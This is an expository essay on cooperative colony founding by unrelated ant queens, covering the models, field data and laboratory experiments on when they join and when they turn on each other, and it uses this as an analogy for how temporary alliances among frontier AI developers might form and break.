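# Cooperating ant queens as a model for temporary alliances among rival AI developers

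## How ant queens found colonies together, and what the comparison with AI companies claims

In some ant species, several unrelated young queens dig a nest and raise their first workers together, then fight until only one queen is alive. Biologists call a newly mated queen who is starting a colony a foundress. Founding a colony with other queens is called pleometrosis, founding one alone is called haplometrosis, and queens who share a founding nest form an association. Most animal cooperation is between relatives, who have a genetic stake in each other's offspring. Unrelated foundresses have no such stake, so their cooperation must have another explanation.

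The queens offer a possible model for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies are similar and compete for much the same prize, but they sometimes cooperate. If their alliances work like the queens' associations, their cooperation now is a poor guide to how they will behave later, and an observer should be able to foresee roughly when it will end. The analogy combines two separate literatures, one on ants and one on AI companies. Its value depends largely on why associations end. Partners might part because their shared danger has passed or because they have nothing left to offer each other, and the break would come at a different time in each case.

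### From the mating flight to the last queen

The cycle starts with a mating flight, which in the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, the most closely studied species, takes place on warm days after heavy rain. Each mated queen lands, breaks off her wings and looks for a nest site on foot. Tschinkel (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Pleometrotic Colony Founding in the Fire Ant*, followed 19 queens from landing. The median search lasted 38 minutes and ended less than two metres from where the queen landed. Each queen digs a burrow, typically about seven centimetres deep, or moves into an existing hole. Groups form during these hours, and membership is fixed once the entrance closes.

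The comparison with an alliance depends partly on whether queens seek company or only shelter. Tschinkel found that fire ant queens strongly prefer ready-made holes, so several may share a burrow only because each wanted to get off the surface. When he tethered a queen in one of five holes, a second queen chose that hole no more often than chance would predict. When the first queen was free to dig, 22 of 39 newcomers joined her, compared with about eight expected by chance. *Colony co-founding in ants is an active process by queens* (Aron and Deneubourg, 2020) reports that black garden ant queens given two empty chambers gathered in one of them more than random choice would produce. Shelter probably explains part of the clumping, and attraction between queens another part.

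Once the queens have sealed themselves in, those of nearly all species stop feeding. The one known exception is the desert leafcutter *Acromyrmex versicolor*, whose queens go out to forage. *Cooperation among unrelated individuals* (Bernasconi and Strassmann, 1999) describes how the other queens live on stored fat and protein and on glycogen from their wing muscles, which they digest. They feed the larvae from the same reserves, either by regurgitation or with trophic eggs, which never develop and serve as food. A group of queens that pools its reserves produces more workers than one queen can, and in some species produces them sooner.

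Queens in a sealed nest look peaceful, grooming one another and occasionally sharing food. *Altruism and relatedness at colony foundation in social insects* (Strassmann 1989) notes that unrelated ant queens have no dominance hierarchy, while related wasp foundresses have a rigid one. But a fire ant queen in a group loses less weight than a solitary queen and eats some of the eggs in the nest, which a solitary queen does not. In several species, each queen also raises fewer workers in a group than she would alone. Bernasconi and Strassmann cite a field experiment in which groups of ten fire ant queens produced fewer workers in total than single queens did.

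At worker emergence, the first adult workers appear and take over feeding and defending the colony from the queens. They open the nest, forage, and soon start brood raiding, which means stealing eggs, larvae and pupae from neighbouring young colonies. Raids can wipe out more than 90 per cent of the nests in an area long before any colony produces new queens or males. AntWiki's *Polygyny*, a chapter on an online reference site about ants, describes an experiment in which Bartz and Hölldobler staged this process with honeypot ants in 23 laboratory enclosures. All the brood in each enclosure ended up in a single nest. That nest belonged to a colony with five founding queens in 16 enclosures and to a colony with three in the other seven, never to a colony with one or two. Workers often abandoned their own mothers for the winning nest.

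At about the same stage the queens, until then rarely aggressive, turn on one another, and in most of these species they fight to the death. The losers leave no descendants that can reproduce, because their worker daughters are sterile or nearly so. Workers sometimes attack an injured queen, but Bernasconi and Strassmann found little evidence that they favour their own mother. The reduction from several founding queens to one is called secondary monogyny. Less often, the founding queens stay together in the mature colony, which is called primary polygyny.

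This order of events bears on why associations end. Raiding starts only after workers have opened the nests, so the queens begin to kill each other while neighbouring colonies are most dangerous. By then each queen is less useful to the others, because her reserves have become workers that will defend the nest whether or not she lives. The number of first workers largely decides who wins a raid, and adding workers to a one-queen colony raises its chances. However, in laboratory tests, queens trying to take over a strange nest had less success against three resident queens than against one, regardless of how many workers were present. A living queen therefore still helps defend the nest after her workers have emerged, though evidently not enough to stop the others from killing her.

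### Which ants do this, and how biologists know the queens are unrelated

Bernasconi and Strassmann count about a dozen genera with cooperative founding, including fire ants, seed-harvesting ants, leafcutters, honeypot ants, carpenter ants and weaver ants. *Non-kin Cooperation in Ants* (2021) reports examples from all four of the largest ant subfamilies. These species share a way of life more than an ancestry. They are territorial, and workers from a mature colony will destroy a new nest they find nearby. In many ants, a queen founding a colony alone also has an estimated chance of success below one per cent.

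Joint founding varies widely among these species. According to AntWiki, 10 per cent of founding queens were in groups in the Australian meat ant, compared with 97 per cent in the honeypot ant *Myrmecocystus mimicus*. Fire ant nests can hold from one to 17 queens. In the desert harvester *Messor pergandei*, biologists have found up to 28 queens in one nest, but at some sites every queen founds alone.

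Hagen, Smith and Rissing (1988) made the first direct measurements of kinship in two of the desert species, reported in *Genetic Relatedness Among Co-Foundresses of Two Desert Ants*. They dug up 31 associations of the harvester (then named *Veromessor pergandei*) and 26 of the leafcutter around Phoenix, Arizona. They froze the queens, ground them up, and ran the extracts across plates in an electric field to separate variant forms of the same enzyme, which serve as inherited markers. On their relatedness scale, where zero means two queens are no more alike than any two drawn from the population and full sisters in ants score 0.75, the harvester queens scored 0.03.

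For the leafcutters, the estimated relatedness was −0.12, which taken literally would mean that queens avoid their kin. Hagen and colleagues attributed this to a statistical artefact, which is reasonable because only one of the 30 genetic locations they screened varied and the groups were small. The leafcutter estimate is weak on its own, but later work with finer genetic markers supports the general finding. In the table of species compiled for *Ecological Drivers of Non-kin Cooperation in the Hymenoptera* (2022), the highest value for any ant is 0.156, and most are close to zero.

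The behavioural evidence is consistent with the genetic evidence. Rissing and Pollock put together harvester queens collected one to six kilometres apart, and in all nine trials the queens started a joint nest without visible aggression. Large mating flights also scatter sisters so widely that a queen would have little chance of finding one even if she searched.

### Why these associations do not become something larger

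Cooperation has sometimes gone much further than a shared nest. *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) defines a major evolutionary transition as one in which individuals that could once reproduce independently combine into a new and more complex life form. Single cells joined to form bodies this way, and two kinds of microbe joined to form the complex cell from which animals and plants descend. In a 1997 book review, the biologist David Queller divided these transitions into two kinds named after the French revolutionary motto, according to the blog post *David Queller on individuality*. Fraternal transitions unite relatives, such as the cells of a body or the members of an insect colony. Egalitarian transitions unite unrelated partners that each keep reproducing, such as the nucleus of a cell and its mitochondria, which descend from free-living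 bacteria.

Lack of kinship is therefore no absolute bar. *Beyond society* (2009) lists high relatedness among the traits that an organism can do without. Yet it does rule out one form of cooperation, and a short calculation shows which. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, state the standard condition for the evolution of self-sacrifice, Hamilton's rule, in this form:

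$$r_b b > r_c c$$

Here *b* is the reproductive benefit to those who receive help, *c* is the reproduction lost, and each *r* is the helper's relatedness to the individuals concerned. A worker ant can satisfy the condition because she raises her own sisters. A foundress who gave up her own offspring (relatedness ½) to help an unrelated partner's (relatedness 0) would need 0 × *b* to exceed ½ × *c*, which is impossible however large *b* is. Natural selection therefore cannot favor her becoming the other queen's helper. She can gain by joining only while she might still become the queen who reproduces, and only if her chance of doing so, times the group's chance of success, exceeds her chance of success alone.

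The remaining route is the egalitarian one, in which both partners would have to keep breeding inside the common colony. Most associations dissolve before reaching that stage, partly because the partners duplicate each other. A nucleus and a mitochondrion do different jobs and cannot replace each other, whereas a second ant queen brings another store of fat and another pair of ovaries. These are valuable while reserves are short but nearly redundant afterwards, because one queen can usually lay as many eggs as a small workforce can rear. *Non-kin Cooperation in Ants* suggests that many of these associations could be described as competitive rather than cooperative.

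### The comparison as four claims

Applied to AI companies, the ant model makes four claims, and each could prove false of the companies while remaining true of the ants.

1. Similar, unrelated rivals cooperate while a danger threatens them all. It would count against this if developers cooperated just as readily with no outside danger in view, or if their partnerships mostly joined unlike firms, a chip supplier and a model developer for instance, who have ordinary commercial reasons to work together.

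2. Each partner holds back for the later contest. In ants nobody need suppose foresight, since selection can favour queens who spend less when they have company. The measure for ants is a queen's output in a group against her output alone. The equivalent for a company would be the staff, computing power and unpublished results it puts into a joint project, set against what it spends on the same problem by itself.

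3. The alliance ends at a point that an outsider could name in advance. For queens the point is worker emergence, though it is less exact than the textbook version implies. In one field experiment with *Messor pergandei*, queens died before any worker appeared in 84 per cent of the multiple-queen colonies, and fire ant queens in groups of four also die early more often than queens alone. With companies the test is only fair if somebody names the event before the break, since afterwards almost any event can be made to fit.

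4. One member takes everything. That is the usual result in ants, but there are populations, among them some of the Californian harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus*, where unrelated queens share a colony for good. An AI industry that settled into several lasting developers of similar strength would contradict the claim.

### What corresponds to what

| In the ants | Among AI companies | How good the match is |
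|---|---|---|
| Foundress | A frontier developer | Fairly close: similar to its rivals and able to start alone |
| Body reserves | Investors' money, and the staff and computing power it buys | Partial: a company can raise more, a sealed-in queen cannot |
| Worker | An AI system that earns revenue or does research for its developer | Loose |
| Worker emergence | The point at which such systems supply what partners used to supply | Loose: there is no single date |
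| Brood raid | Hiring away staff, or adversarial distillation | Partial |
| Mature colony | An established technology company, or a state, able to crush a newcomer | Loose |
| Final fight | The contest for the market, or for control of the most capable systems | Loose: companies can merge or divide a market |

The hardest part of the comparison is deciding what corresponds to the ants' workers, and most of the comparison depends on it. AI systems fit the timing better than employees do. They arrive after a long period of spending from reserves, they bring in income, and they may come to do research that a company would otherwise need partners for. Employees also resemble workers, since they sustain and defend the firm and, like honeypot workers, may desert to a stronger one. But a company has employees from its first day, so if they are the workers, nothing corresponds to worker emergence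 and the model can't be used to predict when the alliance will break. If AI systems are the workers, the dangerous moment for an alliance comes when a developer's own systems make its partners' contributions unnecessary, whether or not the outside threat has eased.

Ant raids resemble adversarial distillation more in motive than in effect. In adversarial distillation, a company trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model, violating the rival's terms of use. The rival keeps its model but loses some of its lead, whereas a raided nest loses its brood. Hiring away a rival's research team is closer to a raid, because the rival loses the team.

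Mature colonies raise a different difficulty, because an ant colony is either newly founded or long established, while an AI company can resemble both. Google was large and profitable well before the present competition in general AI models began, so it belongs in the table twice, as one of the foundresses and as the kind of neighbour that foundresses band together against.

The word "unrelated" also needs translating from ants to companies. When two queens are unrelated, one queen's offspring carry no more of the other's genes than a stranger's would, so neither gains from her partner's success once the partner stops being useful to her. Two companies with no owners in common are in a similar position. Shared ownership is about the closest companies come to being related, because an investor with shares in both profits if either one wins and has a reason to prevent a ruinous fight.

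## Theory: when it pays to join a rival and when it pays to turn on her

Since an unrelated queen gains only if she is herself the survivor, her decision to join comes down to comparing two probabilities. Let *s*(*n*) stand for the chance that a colony with *n* founding queens succeeds, meaning that it lives long enough to produce new queens and males. If the queens are evenly matched, each has a one-in-*n* chance of being the survivor, and joining pays when

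$$\frac{s(n)}{n} > s(1)$$

Under this joining rule, two queens who share equally both gain only if a pair's chance of success is more than double a lone queen's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone queen has a 0.05 chance and a pair has 0.12. Each partner gets half of 0.12, or 0.06, which beats 0.05, so a queen should join. If the pair's chance were 0.09, it would still be far higher than a lone queen's, but each partner would get only 0.045, so a queen should stay alone.

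Most queens are not evenly matched. If a queen's chance of winning the final fight is *w*, she should join when *w* × *s*(*n*) > *s*(1). With *w* = 0.4, *s*(*n*) = 0.12 and *s*(1) = 0.05, joining gives her 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048, slightly less than 0.05, so she should walk on and found alone. But if she has a 20 per cent chance of dying before she finds another site, her solo prospects fall to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and she should join even though the other queen would probably kill her in the final fight.

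The model for equal queens used here comes from Bartz and Hölldobler's (1982) study of honeypot ants, *Colony Founding in Myrmecocystus mimicus Wheeler*. Nonacs (1989), in *Competition and kin discrimination in colony founding by social Hymenoptera*, added differences in strength and the search for a site. In that model, a queen comes upon possible sites one at a time, some of them occupied, and decides at each whether to stay or move on. Nonacs solved the problem by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last possible choice to find the best decision at each earlier one.

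In the model's solution, a partner's strength matters more than her kinship. Wasps usually survive the move from one site to the next and gain reliably from company, so they can be choosy about both. Ant queens often die between sites, and their gains from company vary, so they should join others only under some conditions, sometimes judging strength but almost never kinship. The studies then available supported the prediction about kinship but offered little evidence about strength. Tschinkel reports that Nonacs later had queens choose between partners and found that they joined the lighter one, who was likely to be the weaker opponent.

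Tschinkel's work supports the part of the argument about danger on the surface. Fire ant queens who dug a complete chamber raised as many young afterwards as queens who had not, so a ready-made hole saves them little effort. He concluded that the hole's main value is to get a queen quickly away from predators and dry air. This is evidence that searching is risky, but it doesn't measure the risk, and he added that nobody had weighed all the advantages and disadvantages for any species.

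Every queen would do best with a partner she can beat, so no pair can be ideal for both members. In the invented example, each queen needs at least a 0.05/0.12 = 0.42 chance of winning to gain from pairing, so both gain only if neither has more than a 0.58 chance. A newcomer at an occupied nest faces the dangerous walk if she leaves, so she gains by joining even with a 0.33 chance. The resident faces no walk, so she still does better without a newcomer who has more than a 0.58 chance of beating her. Agreement is easier when queens cannot judge one another's strength, because selection then acts on their average chances of winning, which are even. Bernasconi and Strassmann argue that such queens do best in groups of similar size or weight.

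### How many partners are worth having

Bartz and Hölldobler put measurements into the rule. They kept honeypot queens in test tubes in groups of different sizes, counted the workers about seven weeks later, and fitted a curve to the counts:

$$f(n) = -2.88 + 4.28n - 0.377n^2$$

Here *f*(*n*) is the number of workers in a colony with *n* founding queens, which they used as a stand-in for its eventual success. Putting whole numbers into the curve gives these values:

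| Founding queens | Workers in the colony | Workers per queen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

A colony does best with between five and six queens, but an individual queen does best with about three. Most groups in the field had two to four members, close to the individual optimum. Deaths before workers emerged are consistent with this, since 71 per cent of solitary queens died, against 15 or 16 per cent in groups of three or four. However, the curve accounts for less than half of the variation in worker numbers, and the number of workers at seven weeks is only a proxy for the number of new queens years later. Still, group size apparently follows what benefits each queen more closely than what benefits the group.

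The table also shows a conflict between residents and newcomers. Three queens already in a nest lose by letting in a fourth, but a queen outside, who would average one worker alone, gains by joining any group that would still have fewer than eight queens. Bartz and Hölldobler expected residents to shut out latecomers, perhaps by sealing the entrance, once the group reached about the size that was best for each resident. But when they released a queen beside a burrow that another was digging, she joined without a fight in 16 of 20 trials and wandered off in the other four.

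They also calculated that if a queen counted a related partner's success as partly her own, her best group size would rise from the individual optimum of 2.8 towards the colony optimum of 5.7. It would reach 5.7 if she valued her partner's success as much as her own.

### Holding back while the nest is closed

So far a queen's odds in the final fight have been fixed from the day she joined. If she can improve them by saving body reserves that would otherwise feed the brood, she faces the same kind of trade-off as fishermen who share a fishing ground. Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, describes an individual's success as its share of a common resource multiplied by the resource's total value. Competing harder raises the share but lowers the total.

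Suppose two equal queens start a colony with the 0.12 chance from the earlier example. If one holds back, her chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the colony's chance falls to 0.11. Her overall chance is then 0.066 and her partner's is 0.044. If both hold back, each again has a 0.5 chance of winning, but the colony's chance falls to 0.10, which leaves each queen with 0.05. Each does better by holding back whatever her partner does, so both hold back and end up with the same chance they would have had alone.

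In Frank's model, competition increases with group size. For unrelated partners who meet at random, the stable level of competition, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 − 1/*N*, where *N* is the size of the group. That is 0.5 for a pair and 0.9 for a group of ten, which leaves the larger group with a tenth of the resource's potential value. This may partly explain why fire ant groups of ten raised fewer workers than single queens did.

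On Frank's account, unrelated partners can still cooperate if something represses competition within the group. In the example, suppose a queen's odds stay even however much she holds back. Holding back then gives her 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055, against 0.06 for full effort, so she contributes fully even if she has no regard for her partner. It is uncertain whether real ant queens can improve their odds by holding back. In fire ants, the queen that loses the least weight usually survives, but a larger body may explain both her smaller weight loss and her survival.

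### When killing the partner starts to pay

The same arithmetic shows when to fight. In the invented example, killing a partner at the start lowers the colony's chance from 0.12 to 0.05. A queen who would win 60 per cent of fights therefore gets 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 by attacking then. If the queens share the colony peacefully and each has half of its eventual offspring, she gets 0.06.

Suppose workers have emerged and the colony now has an even chance of succeeding, whether it has one queen or two. Attacking gives a queen 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and sharing gives her 0.25, so she attacks. The two stages are consistent if a pair has a 0.24 chance of reaching worker emergence and a lone queen 0.10, since half the colonies that get that far then succeed. Over the whole cycle, she does best by cooperating while the nest is closed and fighting afterwards, which gives her 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072 at the outset.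 Her cooperation during founding therefore doesn't indicate how she will behave later.

To put this generally, let *p*₂ be the colony's chance of success from a given moment with both queens alive, and *p*₁ its chance with only one. A fight pays for a queen with odds *w* when

$$w > \frac{p_2}{2\,p_1}$$

At the start of the example the right-hand side is 0.12/0.10 = 1.2. No probability exceeds 1, so even a queen certain to win would do worse by fighting. After workers emerge the right-hand side is 0.5, so a queen gains by fighting if she is even slightly more likely to win than to lose. Neither queen gains by killing the other as long as having both alive at least doubles the colony's chances.

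Between those extremes the threshold falls gradually, because each queen's reserves pass steadily into the brood. If, halfway through, two queens have a 0.30 chance and one would have 0.20, a queen with more than a 75 per cent chance of winning a fight already gains by attacking. Some fights can therefore occur in the model before any worker appears, and it predicts that badly matched queens will start them. Bernasconi and Strassmann similarly suggest that early aggression is rarer between queens of equal ability because neither readily challenges the other.

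It is harder to explain why two equal queens would fight. After workers emerge, each queen's prospect is 0.25 if they share and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they fight. Fighting over a fixed prize gains them nothing on average, and any risk of injury makes it a loss. Something else must make fighting worthwhile, and there are several candidates.

The simplest reason to turn on a rival is a better chance of winning the fight. A queen with a 60 per cent chance gains 0.05 by fighting instead of sharing, and her opponent loses 0.05. The opponent would rather share, but either queen can start a fight on her own.

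A first-strike advantage can make even identical queens fight. Suppose a queen who attacks an unprepared partner wins 60 per cent of the time, and a fight leaves the winner injured, so that the colony's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Attacking a peaceful partner yields 0.27, compared with 0.25 for keeping the peace. If the partner is going to attack anyway, attacking too yields 0.225, compared with 0.18 for being caught unprepared. Because waiting is dangerous, both attack, and each ends up with 0.225, less than the 0.25 from sharing.

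Sharing may also be wasteful in itself. If feeding two queens took so much food that the colony's chance of success were 0.4 with both alive and 0.5 with one, equal queens would each get 0.20 by sharing and 0.25 by fighting. The honeypot colonies may have been in this position, since their workers swollen with stored food mostly began to appear after most of the surplus queens had gone. This evidence is ambiguous, because removing queens also killed many workers, and the food stores grew only once the workforce had recovered.

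In those honeypot colonies, it was mostly workers who dragged the losing queens out of the nest, sometimes including their own mothers. Bartz and Hölldobler explain this with an argument by the biologist A. Forsyth. A worker who cannot recognise her mother but can tell which queen is the most productive should keep that queen, because that queen is the most likely to be her mother. They add that workers loyal to their own mothers would wreck cooperation in the raids on which every queen's survival depends. Parties who did not form an association can therefore end it.

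Under this formula, an alliance ends when a partner is no longer useful enough, which can happen even while the shared threat is at its height. Danger affects the stronger queen's choice only through the ratio of *p*₂ to *p*₁. Suppose a new threat halves the colony's chance after worker emergence to 0.25, whether it has one queen or two. The stronger queen still does better by fighting, which gives her 0.15, than by sharing, which gives her 0.125. A worse danger preserves the alliance only if a living partner helps against it, and the end of a threat matters only if the partner was useful because of that threat.

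### Partners who do the same job

Whether a partner stays useful depends largely on what she contributes. Two ant queens both bring stored food and eggs, so once workers arrive, each queen can replace the other, and *p*₂ and *p*₁ become nearly equal.

Partners who do different jobs have less reason to turn on each other. Suppose two founders' colony has a 0.5 chance of success while both are alive and 0.1 if either dies, because neither can do the other's work. A founder certain of winning a fight would get 0.1 by killing her partner and 0.25 by sharing. To gain by attacking, she would need a probability of winning above 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which is impossible. The partners may still quarrel over how to divide the proceeds, but neither gains by eliminating the other, even after the outside danger has gone.

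Some ant queens complement one another for a while. Bernasconi and Strassmann point out that in fungus-growing ants some newly mated queens may not carry the fungus, so a group is more likely to have a crop. Weaver ant queens can together pull leaves into position for a nest, whereas a lone queen can only join leaves that already overlap. Both advantages are limited to founding, because a second queen adds little once the fungus is growing or workers can pull the leaves. Complementary partners are therefore safe only as long as nobody else in the nest can do their work. Two companies training similar AI models would be replaceable partners, while a model developer and a chip maker would be complementary until one of them learned to do the other's work.

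### What a common enemy changes

The popular explanation of such alliances is that a common enemy holds them together. *Common-enemy effects* (De Jaegher, 2021), a survey across several disciplines, separates the mechanisms that share this name. In some models, a threat makes each partner's effort more critical to the result. Others treat an alliance as a coalition against a rival in a contest, or formalise the principle that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Experiments have also examined how competition between groups changes people's behaviour within them. The first mechanism is the one that matters for ant queens, because it needs no loyalty or memory.

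Whether joint defence can last depends on the kind of threat. In the game described in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, the value of defence against a natural danger depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Each defender can then leave the work to the others and still get most of the protection, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Against a hostile opponent, the value of defence depends on the smallest effort, much as a wall is only as good as its lowest stretch. That makes the game a stag hunt, in which each player does best by contributing if the others do, so joint effort can last. The paper infers that a well-meaning government may prefer not to tell the public when a threat is only natural.

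A worse threat can also reduce cooperation. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*, distinguish two effects of harsher conditions. A partner who abandons a joint effort suffers more from her own desertion (the boomerang effect), and a partner who starts an effort alone achieves less (the sucker effect).

In an invented example, two partners can each contribute to a shared defence. It is worth 10 to each of them if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, it is worth 5 to each in mild conditions but only 1 in harsh ones, where half a defence is nearly useless.

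| Cost of contributing | Stable outcome in mild conditions | Stable outcome in harsh conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both contribute | Both contribute, or neither does |
| 6 | Neither contributes | Both contribute, or neither does |

When contributing requires a large sacrifice, harsh conditions make possible an alliance that mild conditions would rule out. When the sacrifice is small, cooperation is certain in mild conditions but can collapse in harsh ones. In both cases, harsh conditions help keep partners together if they already contribute and discourage those who have not started. If AI companies resembled these players, a new danger would more reliably strengthen an existing agreement than prompt a new one.

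The effect of harsher conditions also depends on who benefits from the protection. When outsiders cannot be excluded, harsher conditions can raise or lower cooperation, as in the table. De Jaegher (2019), in *Harsh environments*, found that harsher conditions reduce cooperation for club goods, whose benefits go only to contributors. With a club good, a deserter in the example already gets nothing and so has nothing more to lose when conditions worsen. The boomerang effect therefore disappears, and only the discouragement of lone contributors remains.

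Ant queens face both situations in turn. A nest's protection is like a club good, because a queen who stays out gets none of it. Once she is inside, the workers are like a public good, because she benefits from them whether or not she has fed them generously. Harsher conditions can therefore affect her willingness to join and her willingness to contribute differently. Strassmann reports that cooperation between unrelated queens is favoured where colonies are clumped and raiding is common. Under the joining rule, a common enemy strengthens the case for joining only if it cuts a lone queen's chance by a larger proportion than a pair's. For example, if raids cut a lone queen's chance from 0.05 to 0.01 and a pair's only from 0.12 to 0.06, an equal partner gets three times what she would get alone. A predator that halved both chances would not strengthen the case for joining.

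An enemy may also adapt. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) models an attacker who chooses how many attacks to make on two defenders. The common-enemy effect appears under a fairly wide range of conditions when the number of attacks is fixed, but only where the defenders' efforts depend least on each other when the attacker chooses the number.

The enemy of an association of ant queens is often another association, so the alliances create part of the danger they guard against. Bartz and Hölldobler propose that competition among crowded young colonies first favoured joint founding, that joint founding allowed raiding to evolve, and that raiding then put queens who founded alone at a disadvantage. If this is right, the threat lasts as long as neighbouring queens also have partners.

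### Does restraint need group selection?

Biologists disagree about what kind of selection could make unrelated queens hold back from exploiting one another. Adams and Tschinkel (1995), in *Effects of Foundress Number on Brood Raids and Queen Survival*, describe research on joint founding as an attempt to find when the advantages of a group outweigh competition inside it. Group selection is one way to describe how those advantages could win out. A trait can leave a queen worse off than her nestmates and still spread, because nests whose members have it outlast nests whose members lack it.

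Shaffer, Sasaki and colleagues (2016), in *The foundress's dilemma*, argue that each queen of the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus* is under pressure to fight, and that only competition between nests restrains them. In their laboratory groups, queens who attacked nestmates outlived the tolerant ones, but groups with an aggressor died out sooner than groups without one. Their simulation favoured tolerance only when colonies were crowded enough to compete intensely.

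Bernasconi and Strassmann disagree, arguing that group selection "need not be invoked". In their view, a queen joins a group because it raises her own expected success, and she contributes because her colony would otherwise fail. They also doubt that there is much altruism to explain, given the egg-eating and the smaller output per queen in shared nests.

The earlier example of holding back shows where the two sides disagree. With those numbers, a queen who contributed fully did worse than one who held back, whatever her partner did. Full contribution therefore cannot spread if pairs form at random. It would need something like group selection, or a tendency for queens who contribute fully to meet each other. But suppose the colony's chance fell to 0.08 rather than 0.11 when one queen held back, and to 0.05 when both did. With a partner who contributes fully, holding back would then yield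 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048, less than the 0.06 from contributing fully. With a partner who holds back, contributing fully yields 0.032 and holding back 0.025. A queen now does better by contributing fully in both cases, so individual advantage is enough to favor it, even though she still gets less than a partner who holds back.

The disagreement is thus largely about how steeply a colony's prospects fall when one queen saves herself, which biologists can in principle measure. The rest is a choice of how to describe the same process. Shaffer and colleagues accept that their account could be stated entirely in terms of the expected success of each type of queen, and that models of group selection and individual inclusive fitness are mathematically equivalent. They prefer the language of groups because it makes the conflict between queen and colony easier to see.

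Selection among groups requires many groups, where failed groups disappear and successful ones found new groups. A handful of AI developers with a few agreements between them meets almost none of these conditions. If restraint between rivals depended on group selection, any restraint the companies showed would have to benefit each of them individually.

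## Laboratory experiments: what ends the association and who survives

Researchers can measure in a test tube how much a partner adds to a colony and whether the reserves a queen saves help her when the queens fight each other. They collect queens from the ground after a mating flight, house them alone or together, and do not need to feed them until workers emerge. Most of this work is on the black garden ant *Lasius niger* and the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, whose associations usually end with a single surviving queen.

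### Choosing a partner

Aron and Deneubourg tested how strongly black garden ant queens are drawn together by releasing two, four or eight of them into a dish with two empty chambers and counting the queens in each chamber a day later. In trials where every queen had taken shelter, pairs shared a chamber 91 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen independently. Groups of four were all in one chamber in 78 per cent of trials (12.5 per cent expected), and groups of eight in 76 per cent (less than 1 per cent expected).

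Sommer and Hölldobler found no such attraction in 1995, when they gave queens a choice between an empty chamber and one that already held a queen. Aron and Deneubourg reply that the sample was small and that the 1995 paper is unclear about how the resident queen was kept in place. A queen that cannot move may attract fewer others, which would also fit the finding that tethered fire ant queens attracted no more queens than expected by chance.

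The dish was also much more crowded than open ground. In nature only 18 to 25 per cent of new *L. niger* nests hold more than one queen, and Aron and Deneubourg suspect that queens seldom meet. Their one-day experiment shows that queens seek company, but not that they would have stayed to raise brood together.

It is harder to establish which partner a queen prefers. Teggers, Deegener and Libbrecht (2021), in *Fecundity determines the outcome of founding queen associations in ants*, tethered one black garden ant queen in each of two tubes, let a third roam between them, and filmed them for 12 hours. They counted a choice only if the roaming queen stayed in one tube for the last hour and was still there the next day. In 27 of 45 trials, she never settled or a tethered queen escaped. The researchers then housed the chosen and rejected queens alone and counted their brood every week. The chosen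 queens laid fewer eggs at their peak than the rejected ones, as one would expect if queens pick opponents they can beat.

That is weak support, because after two deaths the comparison rested on 16 chosen and 16 rejected queens, and only one of four measures showed an effect. The two groups did not differ in larvae, pupae or body size. Teggers and colleagues add that a queen who loses her companion after a day may lay fewer eggs because of the stress. Or the most fertile queens may have had no interest in a partner, since they could start a competitive colony alone.

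### What a second queen adds

To measure how much a second queen helps, Teggers and colleagues set up 15 nests with one queen and 15 with two, and counted the brood three times a week for 53 days. Pairs produced their first eggs and larvae no sooner than single queens, but their first pupae and workers appeared earlier. From then on, the pairs' workforce grew about 1.7 times as fast (fitted slopes of 1.01 and 0.59).

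The likely reason is that the pairs' larvae had more food. Pairs laid more eggs but did not have detectably more larvae. However, more of their larvae reached the pupal stage, and they reached it earlier. Ant larvae eat eggs, including viable ones, so the second queen's eggs probably served mainly as food.

Per queen, the pairs raised about as many workers as solitary foundresses did, and fewer larvae. Under the joining rule, two evenly matched queens who raise just twice as many workers as one queen gain from pairing only if doubling a colony's workers more than doubles its chance of success, or if an early start is itself an advantage. Either could easily be true where the bigger colony wins the raid and takes all the brood, but we can't tell by counting workers in test tubes.

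### Conflict in the closed nest

Fire ant queens in larger founding groups each raise fewer young, mostly because more brood are lost after the eggs are laid. Tschinkel (1993), in *Resource Allocation, Brood Production and Cannibalism during Colony Founding*, housed queens in groups of one, two, four, seven and ten and counted their brood after 7, 14 and 24 days. The number of eggs rose almost in proportion to the number of queens, but the number of older brood did not. Between day 7 and day 14, nests with one queen lost 44 per cent of their developing brood and nests with ten lost 88 per cent. Most of the extra losses were of larvae, and queens in larger groups finished founding heavier. Tschinkel inferred that the other ants in the nest had probably eaten the missing larvae. Queens also ate dead nestmates, and those that did lost much less weight in raising a given number of workers.

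Tschinkel's solitary queens lost about 54 per cent of their live weight and 73 per cent of their fat while founding colonies. A queen that loses less in a group is not necessarily shirking, because she has fewer young to look after.

Bernasconi and Keller (1998), in *Phenotype and individual investment in cooperative foundress associations of the fire ant*, tested whether queens with a companion lose less weight because they have less work or because they respond to the companion herself. They kept 128 queens alone for two weeks, then gave half of them a companion. They also swapped the broods, so that some queens in each condition had the workload of a solitary queen and others had the lighter load of a queen in a pair. From day 10 to day 21, queens with a companion lost 21 per cent of their weight and queens without one lost 26 per cent. The workload made no detectable difference. Queens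 were therefore responding to the companion, either by giving less to the brood or by eating eggs.

Black garden ants behave in a similar way. For *Selfish strategies and honest signalling* (2010), Holman, Dreier and d'Ettorre moved cocoons into and out of nests that held one, two or three queens. According to Live Science's *Queen Ant Will Sacrifice Colony to Retain Throne*, colonies that received extra cocoons were 25 per cent less productive than colonies left alone, and those that lost cocoons were 18 per cent more productive. Queens with ample brood reduced their effort only when they had competitors in the nest. If they had been saving effort merely because the colony had enough young, solitary queens would have done the same.

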